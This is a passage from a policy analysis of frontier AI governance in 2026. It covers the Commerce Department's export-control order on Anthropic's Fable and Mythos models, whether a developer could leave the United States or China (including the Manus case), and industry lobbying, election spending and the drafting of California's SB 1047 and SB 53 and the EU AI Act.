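Some of this extended existing work, since Anthropic had been giving officials models to test for nearly two years. Its announcement describes no penalty for breaking the commitments, but Anthropic has a strong reason to keep them because Commerce could send another letter. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar government actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

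Anthropic also said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a transparent and fair process. It objected to a private letter that gave no specific reasons and no explanation of how the company could satisfy the government.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, which let lawyers check the authority he had claimed. He cited two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither fits the order well, because the order also covered people with no link to those services, such as a Canadian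 nurse asking Fable for a recipe.

Both provisions also require something to export. Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the designation case, found the legal basis for the June order more plausible. He distinguished three things Commerce might have meant to control.

| What Commerce controls | Argument that it is an export | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself, so a foreign employee who handles them receives it | Customers never receive the weights, so the control would miss them |
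| Dangerous answers | An answer could contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks | Lutnick named no such answers or items |
| Any use of the running model | A foreigner gains the model's abilities, and could train a copy on its answers | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service, outside its rules |

The case for controlling weights is the strongest, and the Commerce Department could use such controls against a developer that tried to take its weights abroad. Controls applied to staff could stop foreign researchers at Anthropic from working on the safeguards that worried the government.

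The order's effect on ordinary users depended on the claim about remote use. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on software that customers use over the internet. BIS concluded that such use is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

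For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce also had to show a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release must reveal the technology, not just offer potential access to it. A Fable user sees an answer but never the weights, design or source code.

Commerce could respond that a model's answers give the technology away indirectly through distillation, in which a competitor sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule leaves out finished software programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code with much effort. The same reasoning should apply to distillation, at least when a user asks a few questions, but it is less convincing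 for a company that sends millions.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would close this gap by letting BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still awaiting final passage at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

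IEEPA covers more kinds of transaction than the export rules do, but it would not have given the government a much safer legal basis, because a developer could have invoked its exception for informational materials.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, before Anthropic had gone to court. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Fable and its answers were informational materials. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court little to undo, so these legal questions may stay open until Commerce sends another letter.

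Anthropic obeyed an order of doubtful legality because ignoring it risked heavy penalties and a lawsuit could have taken months. A home government can therefore get quick results from a power it might later lose in court.

### What the government needs from developers

The United States has found it much easier to stop Anthropic from doing something than to make it do something. Commerce took two models offline in an evening. The Pentagon negotiated for months, threatened the company, designated it and won in an appeals court, but still did not get the contract it wanted. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

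On CNBC on 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, again called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description is broader than the two bans in the court record, and his complaint suggests that Anthropic had not given way.

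Public contracts gave the government little leverage. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was roughly $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion by June, according to Particle News, so the contract came to at most 0.7% of the first figure and 0.2% of the second. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that Anthropic "still relies heavily on federal contracts", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

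Anthropic stood to lose more than the contract, because other agencies and military contractors also buy Claude. It told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" when they refused to suspend the designation in April. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between February and June, so the dispute did not cripple the company, though it might have if Amazon and Google had obeyed Hegseth's ban literally.

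The government could not easily do without Anthropic either. The Pentagon barred contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. CNBC reported that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract immediately after the designation, with one message describing the two sides as "very close". In August the government and Anthropic were still discussing how to use Mythos in sensitive work.

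This dependence has limits, because Anthropic has competitors. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. The government needs a specific company if that company's model finds software weaknesses that the others miss, but if several models are about equally good, it needs only one of their makers to agree. It would have a harder time if all the leading developers refused the same terms.

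In the June negotiations, the government got better safeguards and a promise of earlier access to new models, while Anthropic got its models back without having to apply for a licence for each foreign customer. Anthropic had another reason to settle, because open hostility with the administration could have obstructed its stock market plans, as Bove points out. It did not get a published standard for when officials may withdraw a model, so its models could be withdrawn again.

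Other developers also had reason to cooperate. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting companies to show the government their models before release. On 26 June, with Fable still offline, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called the restriction a short-term step. The developer might have agreed without the letter to Anthropic, but after 12 June every American developer knew what Commerce might do to one that refused.

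Each time the United States uses these powers, however, it could lose some of its power over AI abroad, even if no developer leaves the country. Foreign hospitals, banks and ministries that relied on Fable lost it overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that such bans will push other governments to build their own systems, often from Chinese models that they can download and run themselves. Nineteen days is too short for such a shift to show up in national purchasing figures, so this remains a forecast.

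## Could a frontier developer leave the United States or China?

A developer that objects to the kind of power Commerce used in June might consider moving. Whether it could leave depends on where it wants to go and whether its government opposes the move.

Moving from California to another American state is the easiest kind of departure. The company keeps its chips, banks and customers, and California has no general power to stop a business from leaving. California's attorney general gained some influence over where OpenAI has its headquarters only because he supervises charitable assets. But a company that moves is still subject to federal law, and to most of California's frontier AI law if it still sells there.

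A developer could also move to an allied country with Washington's consent. Governments sometimes let a leading company go. Britain allowed Google to buy DeepMind in 2014, although the staff stayed in London. With consent, an American developer could get export licences for what it needed and keep renting American data centres. Washington would probably attach conditions, so the company would not be free of its old government.

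Leaving against the home state's will is much harder, and only that kind of departure would put a company beyond the state's control. People often use evidence about one kind of departure to support claims about another. For example, Elon Musk could move SpaceX's headquarters to Texas without asking anyone, but that doesn't show he could have taken its rockets to Canada.

### The argument that Washington would stop a departure

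In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published in February 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Anders Woodruff argues that a departure of this last kind is probably not feasible. He argues that a developer could not leave in secret, that the president could block the move under existing law, and that a company that abandoned its American assets would fall behind its competitors. He also thinks officials would want to stop the move, and concludes that a threat to leave is a poor bargaining tool.

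The claim that a developer could not move secretly is the hardest to dispute. It would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of employees and move large sums of money. Smugglers often move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions. A listed company such as Anthropic would also have to tell its shareholders. Only the model weights could leave unnoticed. Woodruff expects officials to become suspicious if a very capable model appeared abroad without a long training run, but a developer that already serves customers from foreign data centres may have its weights there legally.

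Woodruff's legal argument relies on export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Taking AI chips out of the country is an export even if the company keeps them, so the Commerce Department can refuse a licence. Under IEEPA, the president could freeze money and block deals in which a foreigner has an interest, and almost any move abroad involves such deals. The government can use both powers without a vote in Congress, and people who violate the controls can go to prison. Banks, shippers and cloud companies would also have to obey, so few of them would help the developer move. Woodruff adds that taking over the company would be legally harder, because a president cannot seize private property without Congress.

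IEEPA is the less certain of the two laws. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and an American company's wish to leave is not obviously one. Woodruff thinks the loss of American control over frontier AI would qualify. He also thinks a recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs under the same act has little relevance, because tariffs are taxes and the act is about blocking transactions. But IEEPA's exception for informational materials might cover model weights, and another exception protects ordinary travel, so the act would not stop employees from leaving the country.

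The law may not have restricted weights at all when Woodruff wrote. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced models on the export control list, but Mayer Brown notes that the Trump administration then adopted a policy of not enforcing that rule. In practice, a developer could send weights to most countries without a licence in February 2026, unless the government acted first. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Commerce formally removed the listing on 19 November 2026. Commerce can still restrict a particular model by private letter, but a developer that copied its weights abroad before the letter came would not have violated that restriction.

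### Leaving without the chips

Woodruff thinks a company that abandoned its American assets and started again would lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead of everyone else. But a government would try hardest to keep a company that far ahead.

A less drastic option is to move the company's headquarters and leadership to, say, Dublin and keep renting data centres in Virginia. This would probably have needed no export licence, because BIS had long treated renting out computing power as a service outside its rules. Woodruff's title is therefore too broad, since a company can leave in this limited sense. But the US government could still act on the data centres and the American companies that own them.

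Washington has also begun to restrict rented computing according to where the customer has its headquarters. Under a rule that BIS (2026) announced on 15 November, data centres anywhere in the world need a licence for advanced American chips if they provide significant computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The rule would not affect a developer in Dublin, but BIS could try to add countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked this authority, so a court might reject the rule.

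Over several years, access to new chips matters more than the chips a developer would leave behind, because each generation soon replaces the last. A company that can wait could therefore afford to lose its old chips, but only if someone will sell it new ones. Woodruff expects the US Commerce Department to threaten to cut foreign chip makers off from American equipment and software if they supply a company that has fled.

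The November rule already gives companies a reason to stay American. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers and users with an American headquarters or parent, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer with a data centre in Singapore could lose that exemption by moving its headquarters to Europe.

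Employees can leave one by one. Woodruff accepts that they could take their private money, but doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete with American companies. Judging by past departures, they could do better than he expects. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 without OpenAI's weights, and within about three years they had a model that rivalled OpenAI's best. But they had American chips and capital. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 with far fewer chips and much less capital, and they have not caught up. Skilled people can therefore rebuild a frontier company from scratch, but they need someone to pay for the computing. Officials would also find it harder to stop gradual departures than a mass departure, because no single event would prompt them to act.

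### Would officials want to stop it?

Woodruff compares the departure of a frontier developer to Lockheed Martin, the maker of American fighter jets, announcing a move to Canada. He expects weeks of front-page coverage and strong pressure on the president to act. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and both parties in Congress have supported limits on chip sales.

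Washington has nevertheless allowed large exports of AI chips, including to China and the Gulf, so commercial interests can prevail over security worries. Woodruff replies that chip sales leave profits and jobs in the United States and make other countries rely on American companies. The government can also stop selling chips later, whereas it would struggle to bring back a company that had left. These are good reasons for a president to treat a departure more strictly than chip sales, but he might not, because the officials who worry about chips going to China have often lost that argument.

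The administration is also divided. BIS described its November rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. A developer that wanted to leave could seek support from individual agencies. Its American investors might lobby for consent if they thought the company would be worth more abroad.

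Woodruff expects the US government to resist a move to an ally as well. It has shown that it will confront allies over security and money by pressing foreign banks to disclose Americans' accounts, threatening allies over chip sales to China, and forcing European companies to follow its sanctions on Iran. He suggests it could limit the damage by prosecuting only the company's leaders and cutting off particular American services.

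If the federal government would block a departure, Congress has little reason to fear a threat to leave the country, as long as the president and Congress agree. A president who opposed a new safety law could make the threat believable by saying he would let companies leave because of it. Woodruff's argument also doesn't apply to threats to leave California or withdraw from the EU, which make up most of the threats developers have made.

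### What the June order adds

Four months after Woodruff wrote, Commerce restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic was not trying to leave, but the order shows how quickly officials could act if it tried. Commerce's letter covered sending or taking the two models out of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to move them to a foreign data centre. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion LegalTech in its suit over the order.

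A single department issued the order on its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, so officials acted without a precedent.

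The government also kept some influence after it withdrew the export controls. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick, in withdrawing them, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on releases of "future models" too. OpenAI limited a release at officials' request that month, although *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company said such a process should not become the long-term default. This supports Woodruff's view that the executive can act fast and that developers tend to obey.

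No court has ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion dropped its suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order also did not restrict Anthropic's chips, bank accounts or headquarters, so it doesn't show whether IEEPA could stop a company from leaving. Anthropic expected to get its models back by negotiating, but a company determined to leave would have strong reason to sue. A judge might suspend an order against it, as Judge Lin did with Pete Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. The government would therefore be likely, but not certain, to stop a company from leaving.

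A constitutional challenge is also possible. After the order, an opinion piece in CounterPunch, a left-wing American magazine, argued that AI models are code and that code is protected speech, citing a 1990s case about encryption software. That precedent is weaker than it seems, because the appeals court withdrew its opinion and never issued another. A judge might also doubt that a model's weights, a trillion numbers no human can read, are speech.

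### Where could it go?

CounterPunch urged AI companies to leave the United States for a country whose government would promise not to interfere in return for investment and tax revenue. It did not name one. The country would need to be rich enough to support a frontier developer and independent enough to resist Washington, and very few countries are both.

The EU is rich but depends on American chips and cloud companies. Canada is closer and friendlier to business, but the United States could badly damage its economy by restricting trade. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have capital and energy, but they also depend on American chips. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the Emirates unless the deal involves only preapproved companies. China can resist American pressure, but a developer that moved there would still be under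 a demanding government.

Money is another obstacle. Start-ups in the United States raised about $340 billion in venture capital in 2025, compared with $58 billion in Europe, according to figures attributed to Crunchbase, which tracks such investment. Anthropic's share sale and private placement in November 2026 together raised almost twice that European total. European governments could add public money, though less easily than the Gulf's state funds, since they would need to persuade taxpayers to spend it on a foreign company that might move again.

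A developer with a big enough technical lead might make its new host country more independent. If a company in Canada built an AI system close to human ability, Canada would have much more bargaining power. But the company would have to leave its original country before it had such a system, while it still needed chips and money from others.

### What would leaving cost Anthropic?

Anthropic would also need a reason to leave. The relocation condition compares the cost of the rules a company would escape with the costs of leaving, which are the move itself, lost sales, worse inputs and the risk of failure. The estimate below applies this condition to Anthropic over five years, assuming its sales stay at their 2026 level.

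Some of the figures in the estimate come from Anthropic's filings and reports about them. These are revenue of $33.2 billion in nine months, or about $44 billion a year, a headcount of 5,300, and $895.4 billion in contractual obligations. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the money it raised in November, come to about $239 billion, a little over a quarter of those obligations. It will therefore have to earn or raise much more, wherever it is based.

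The other inputs are assumptions. American customers might provide 40–80% of revenue, or $18–35 billion a year, which leaves $9–27 billion from other regions. Profit after the cost of serving customers might be 30–60% of revenue. Complying with the EU's AI Act and the American state laws might take from 60 people at $500,000 a year each to 300 people at $1 million each, including outside auditors. That comes to $30–300 million a year, or at most 0.7% of revenue.

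| Over five years | To an ally, with consent | Against Washington's will |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of current frontier laws escaped (E) | Close to zero | At most $1.5 billion |
| Moving staff (M), at $100,000–300,000 each | $0.5–1.6 billion | $0.5–1.6 billion |
| Profit on lost sales (S) | $0–7 billion | $27–106 billion |
| Worse or dearer inputs (I) | Close to zero | $45–224 billion |
| M + S + I | $0.5–8 billion | $72–332 billion |

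If Washington consented to the move, Anthropic might lose up to 5% of its revenue, mainly from government and defence customers, and would go on renting the same data centres. It would escape almost none of the current rules, because nearly all of them apply wherever it sells. If it left against Washington's will, it would, under the table's assumptions, lose all its American customers and the use of 5–25% of the computing it has contracted for. It would then have to pay for capacity it couldn't use or, if a government ban released it from the contracts, buy the same amount elsewhere. The losses of customers and computing partly overlap, since a company with fewer chips has less to sell, but lost sales alone are far larger than the savings. A failed attempt would add to the costs.

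Access to American computing determines the outcome of a hostile departure. One per cent of Anthropic's obligations is about $9 billion, six times the highest estimate for five years of compliance, so no plausible error in that estimate would reverse the outcome.

If Washington consented to a move, the decision would depend mainly on the cost of the rules Anthropic could escape. Moving to an allied country could become worthwhile if a law that applied only to companies based in the United States cost Anthropic somewhere between $100 million and $1.6 billion a year. To justify moving without consent, the law would have to cost $14–66 billion a year, and the lower figure is about a third of Anthropic's current revenue. Audits and paperwork would cost far less than that. A ban on training new models for a year or two might cost nearly that much if competitors abroad kept training, so Woodruff's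 argument about whether Washington would block a departure matters most for the strictest laws.

### Manus and China's limits on leaving

China has already dealt with an AI company that tried to leave. Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, made Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research with little human help. In the summer of 2025, the company turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It kept its core technical staff and stopped serving Chinese customers, according to media reports cited in *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

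Founders and investors called this approach "Singapore-washing" and hoped it would spare them interference from both Beijing and Washington (Small, 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*). Congress had stopped American investors from directly backing Chinese AI companies, so a start-up could gain funding by leaving China even if no Chinese rule burdened it. The relocation condition can count this gain as a negative value of I.

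Beijing does not seem to have prevented the move itself, but it stepped in after Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Officials investigated whether the deal broke Chinese laws on export controls and technology transfer. They also barred two of the founders from leaving the country during the investigation, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. On 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency banned the investment and ordered the parties to undo it.

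They did, although Meta is American and Manus was by then Singaporean. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September and began hiring a team to develop products for the Chinese market. In October it raised more than $500 million in a round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital that included the Chinese technology group Tencent, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. Earlier press reports had valued it at $4 billion, twice what Meta had offered. Both founders had appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September, so they could apparently travel again.

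As of October 2026, Manus was still based in Singapore, but it had lost its American owner and was rebuilding part of its business in China. Beijing got much of what it wanted without moving the company back. The founders lost the sale and reportedly could not travel freely for some months, but their company's reported value was higher afterward.

Manus was also much easier to move than a frontier developer because it builds on other companies' models, so it had no frontier weights or large training centres to take with it. Beijing would have more reason to keep DeepSeek or Alibaba in China. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including those two, now needed official approval to travel abroad. The Straits Times, which carried the report, added that officials were choosing whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, regardless of rank or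 employer.

By September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the number of people affected is unclear. Separate public rules, which took effect on 15 September, allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security, as AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported.

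The United States can therefore withhold chips and money from a developer but lets its researchers leave, whereas China can stop researchers from leaving the country. Restricting researchers suits China because DeepSeek has already published its weights, which anyone abroad can copy, while the staff who could train the next model are harder to replace.

American rules also make leaving China less attractive. If DeepSeek moved to Singapore, it would still need an American licence to get advanced chips there, because it would have no American headquarters or parent. If its ultimate parent stayed in China, the limits on rented computing would also apply.

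Travel limits could still drive away some of the people China wants to keep. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers may now go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to need permission.

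## How do developers change the rules they stay under?

Leaving the United States would cost a frontier developer far more than complying with today's AI laws, so one that dislikes a law has more reason to try to change it than to leave. It can hire lobbyists, propose wording for a bill, pay for election campaigns and advise officials who have few technical experts of their own. It can also ask a higher level of government to override a lower one, as when Congress displaces state law (pre-emption).

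### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI first hired federal lobbyists in November 2023, and Anthropic began lobbying in March 2024. Both still spend much less than Meta or Alphabet, Google's parent company.

| Company | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | about $13.1 million |
| Alphabet | $16.6 million | $9.4 million |
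| Nvidia | $5.0 million | about $2.6 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $2.2 million |

Most of the 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, but it takes its totals from the companies' official filings. The 2026 figures combine first-quarter totals from Fortune (2026) and the campaign group Tech Oversight with second-quarter totals from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Some newspapers give lower figures for Google because they leave out Alphabet's other subsidiaries.

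Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying in the third quarter, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia uses a different legal definition of lobbying from the other two, so its figure is not exactly comparable. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

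These are small sums for such large companies. Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, less than 0.02% of its revenue over the same period.

Only part of this money goes towards opposing safety rules. In the third quarter Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety, export controls and who should pay for data centres' electricity, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity tests and antitrust protection for competitors that share safety information. The filings list the bills a company lobbied on but don't show whether it supported them, so the spending totals can't show what a company wanted.

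Lobbyists in Brussels declare their spending in the EU's transparency register. In October 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the declarations and put the digital industry's total at about €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta declared the most, about €10 million. These figures cover the whole industry and every issue it lobbies on, including privacy and competition law.

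### When does influence become capture?

Developers know a great deal that legislators need to know, so some lobbying improves the law. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, therefore use "regulatory capture" only when a policy harms the public interest and industry influence helped to bring it about. This definition excludes bad laws that no company asked for and good laws that companies campaigned for.

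Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about how the industry influences American AI policy. They sorted the answers into 15 methods, and the experts named four of them most often:

- **Agenda-setting** (15 interviews) means influencing which problems officials discuss and which solutions seem normal.
- **Advocacy** (13) covers lobbying, private meetings and evidence at public hearings.
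- **Academic capture** (10) means influencing researchers, for instance through funding, who then influence policymakers.
- **Information management** (9) means choosing what officials get to know.

Developers can set the legislative agenda without asking anyone for a favour. If the leading developers already publish safety frameworks, legislators may start from those and debate what a framework should contain, without ever considering whether a developer should need a licence.

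Officials are most vulnerable to information management when they cannot run their own tests. In the dispute over Fable in June 2026, for example, Anthropic supplied the comparison showing that other models could find the same software weaknesses. An official who lacked access to those models, or people to test them, would have had to take the company's word.

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies seek strict rules to keep competitors out, which is nearly the opposite danger. According to Wei and colleagues, most people who write about AI and capture consider only Stigler's version.

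The interviews show what informed outsiders believed in 2024, but they don't measure whether influence changed any law, and nobody from the industry took part. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives better evidence about results. It compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI, including six state bills, up to June 2026. It found that the strictest proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law.

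### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their leaders also funded campaigns in the November 2026 midterm elections, mainly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Two networks spent the most on AI policy.

The interest group Leading the Future wants light national regulation instead of differing state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that it had $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Another group, Public First, wants stricter oversight, and one of its committees, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

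Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 had won and two were in races still too close to call, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The gap in success rates is weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Both networks also mostly stayed out of the general election, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler point out in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million, about half its total, on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

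The two networks backed opposite sides in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's frontier AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger sum spent on his side, so the result is hard to attribute to money alone. The contest also drew such strong objections from OpenAI employees that Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, having already given the same amount earlier in the year.

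Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Public First has more reason to expect agreement from two new House members it backed, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law.

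Opponents of regulation will have an advantage when the new Congress meets, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. A bill generally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators can stop it. The Democrats will have a majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and President Trump can veto what they pass. But two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, so a senator who blocks a popular safety bill could lose votes at the next election.

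Companies spend on state elections too. Meta set aside $65 million in 2026 to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is about two and a half times its federal lobbying budget for 2025. Spending on state elections makes sense for a company that wants to avoid strict laws, since state legislatures have passed all the frontier AI laws in the United States so far.

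### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 shows how a bill can change under pressure from companies that disagree. In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed new state agency for frontier models and to stop the state from suing developers before any harm. Wiener dropped the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue. Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

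After vetoing the bill that September, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts what should replace it. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of their advice. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, compute providers and auditors | Developers |
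| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | The same, for large developers |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | Developer only discloses whether it used outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, for a first violation | $1 million per violation |

Since SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, its maximum penalty for a first violation was at least $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53. The audit requirement was the hardest to settle. Legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. According to CSIS, a similar requirement in the first version of New York's RAISE Act met "fierce opposition" and was also dropped.

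Companies did not get everything they asked for. OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat developers that signed the EU's code of practice as complying with California's rules, but SB 53 contains no such general exemption. Illinois then went beyond common practice by requiring yearly audits, so the pattern CSIS found has at least one important exception.

The pattern also doesn't prove capture. Anthropic published a model law on transparency while these bills were under discussion, explicitly to inform the debate, and its proposal resembles what passed. But companies had developed their safety frameworks partly under pressure from governments. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish such frameworks. CSIS calls this a coevolution, in which governments and companies influence each other.

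Putting existing practice into law still matters because a developer that abandons a framework required by SB 53 can be fined, besides losing the goodwill it would lose by abandoning a voluntary one. The law also binds competitors that never adopted the practice. But if the existing practice is too weak to prevent a disaster, a law that copies it will be too. Whether SB 53 counts as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition depends mostly on whether the practice is too weak, which can't be determined by comparing legal texts.

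### The European code and the delay of the AI Act

Wei and colleagues note that companies fought the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI while the Act was still a draft. The rules passed, but the Act left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission, and about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment on successive drafts.

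The first draft, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The final version of July 2025 instead names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It requires outside evaluation but allows exceptions, for instance when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Civil rights groups had opposed the narrower list of risks. Companies had wanted shorter obligations, but the experts also had legal and practical reasons to narrow the list. The drafts alone don't show which of these influences mattered most.

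OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the final code. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act, which applies to developers whether or not they sign the code.

In the same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act's main duties for two years, both for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems such as hiring software. The Commission kept to its timetable for general-purpose models. But in November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

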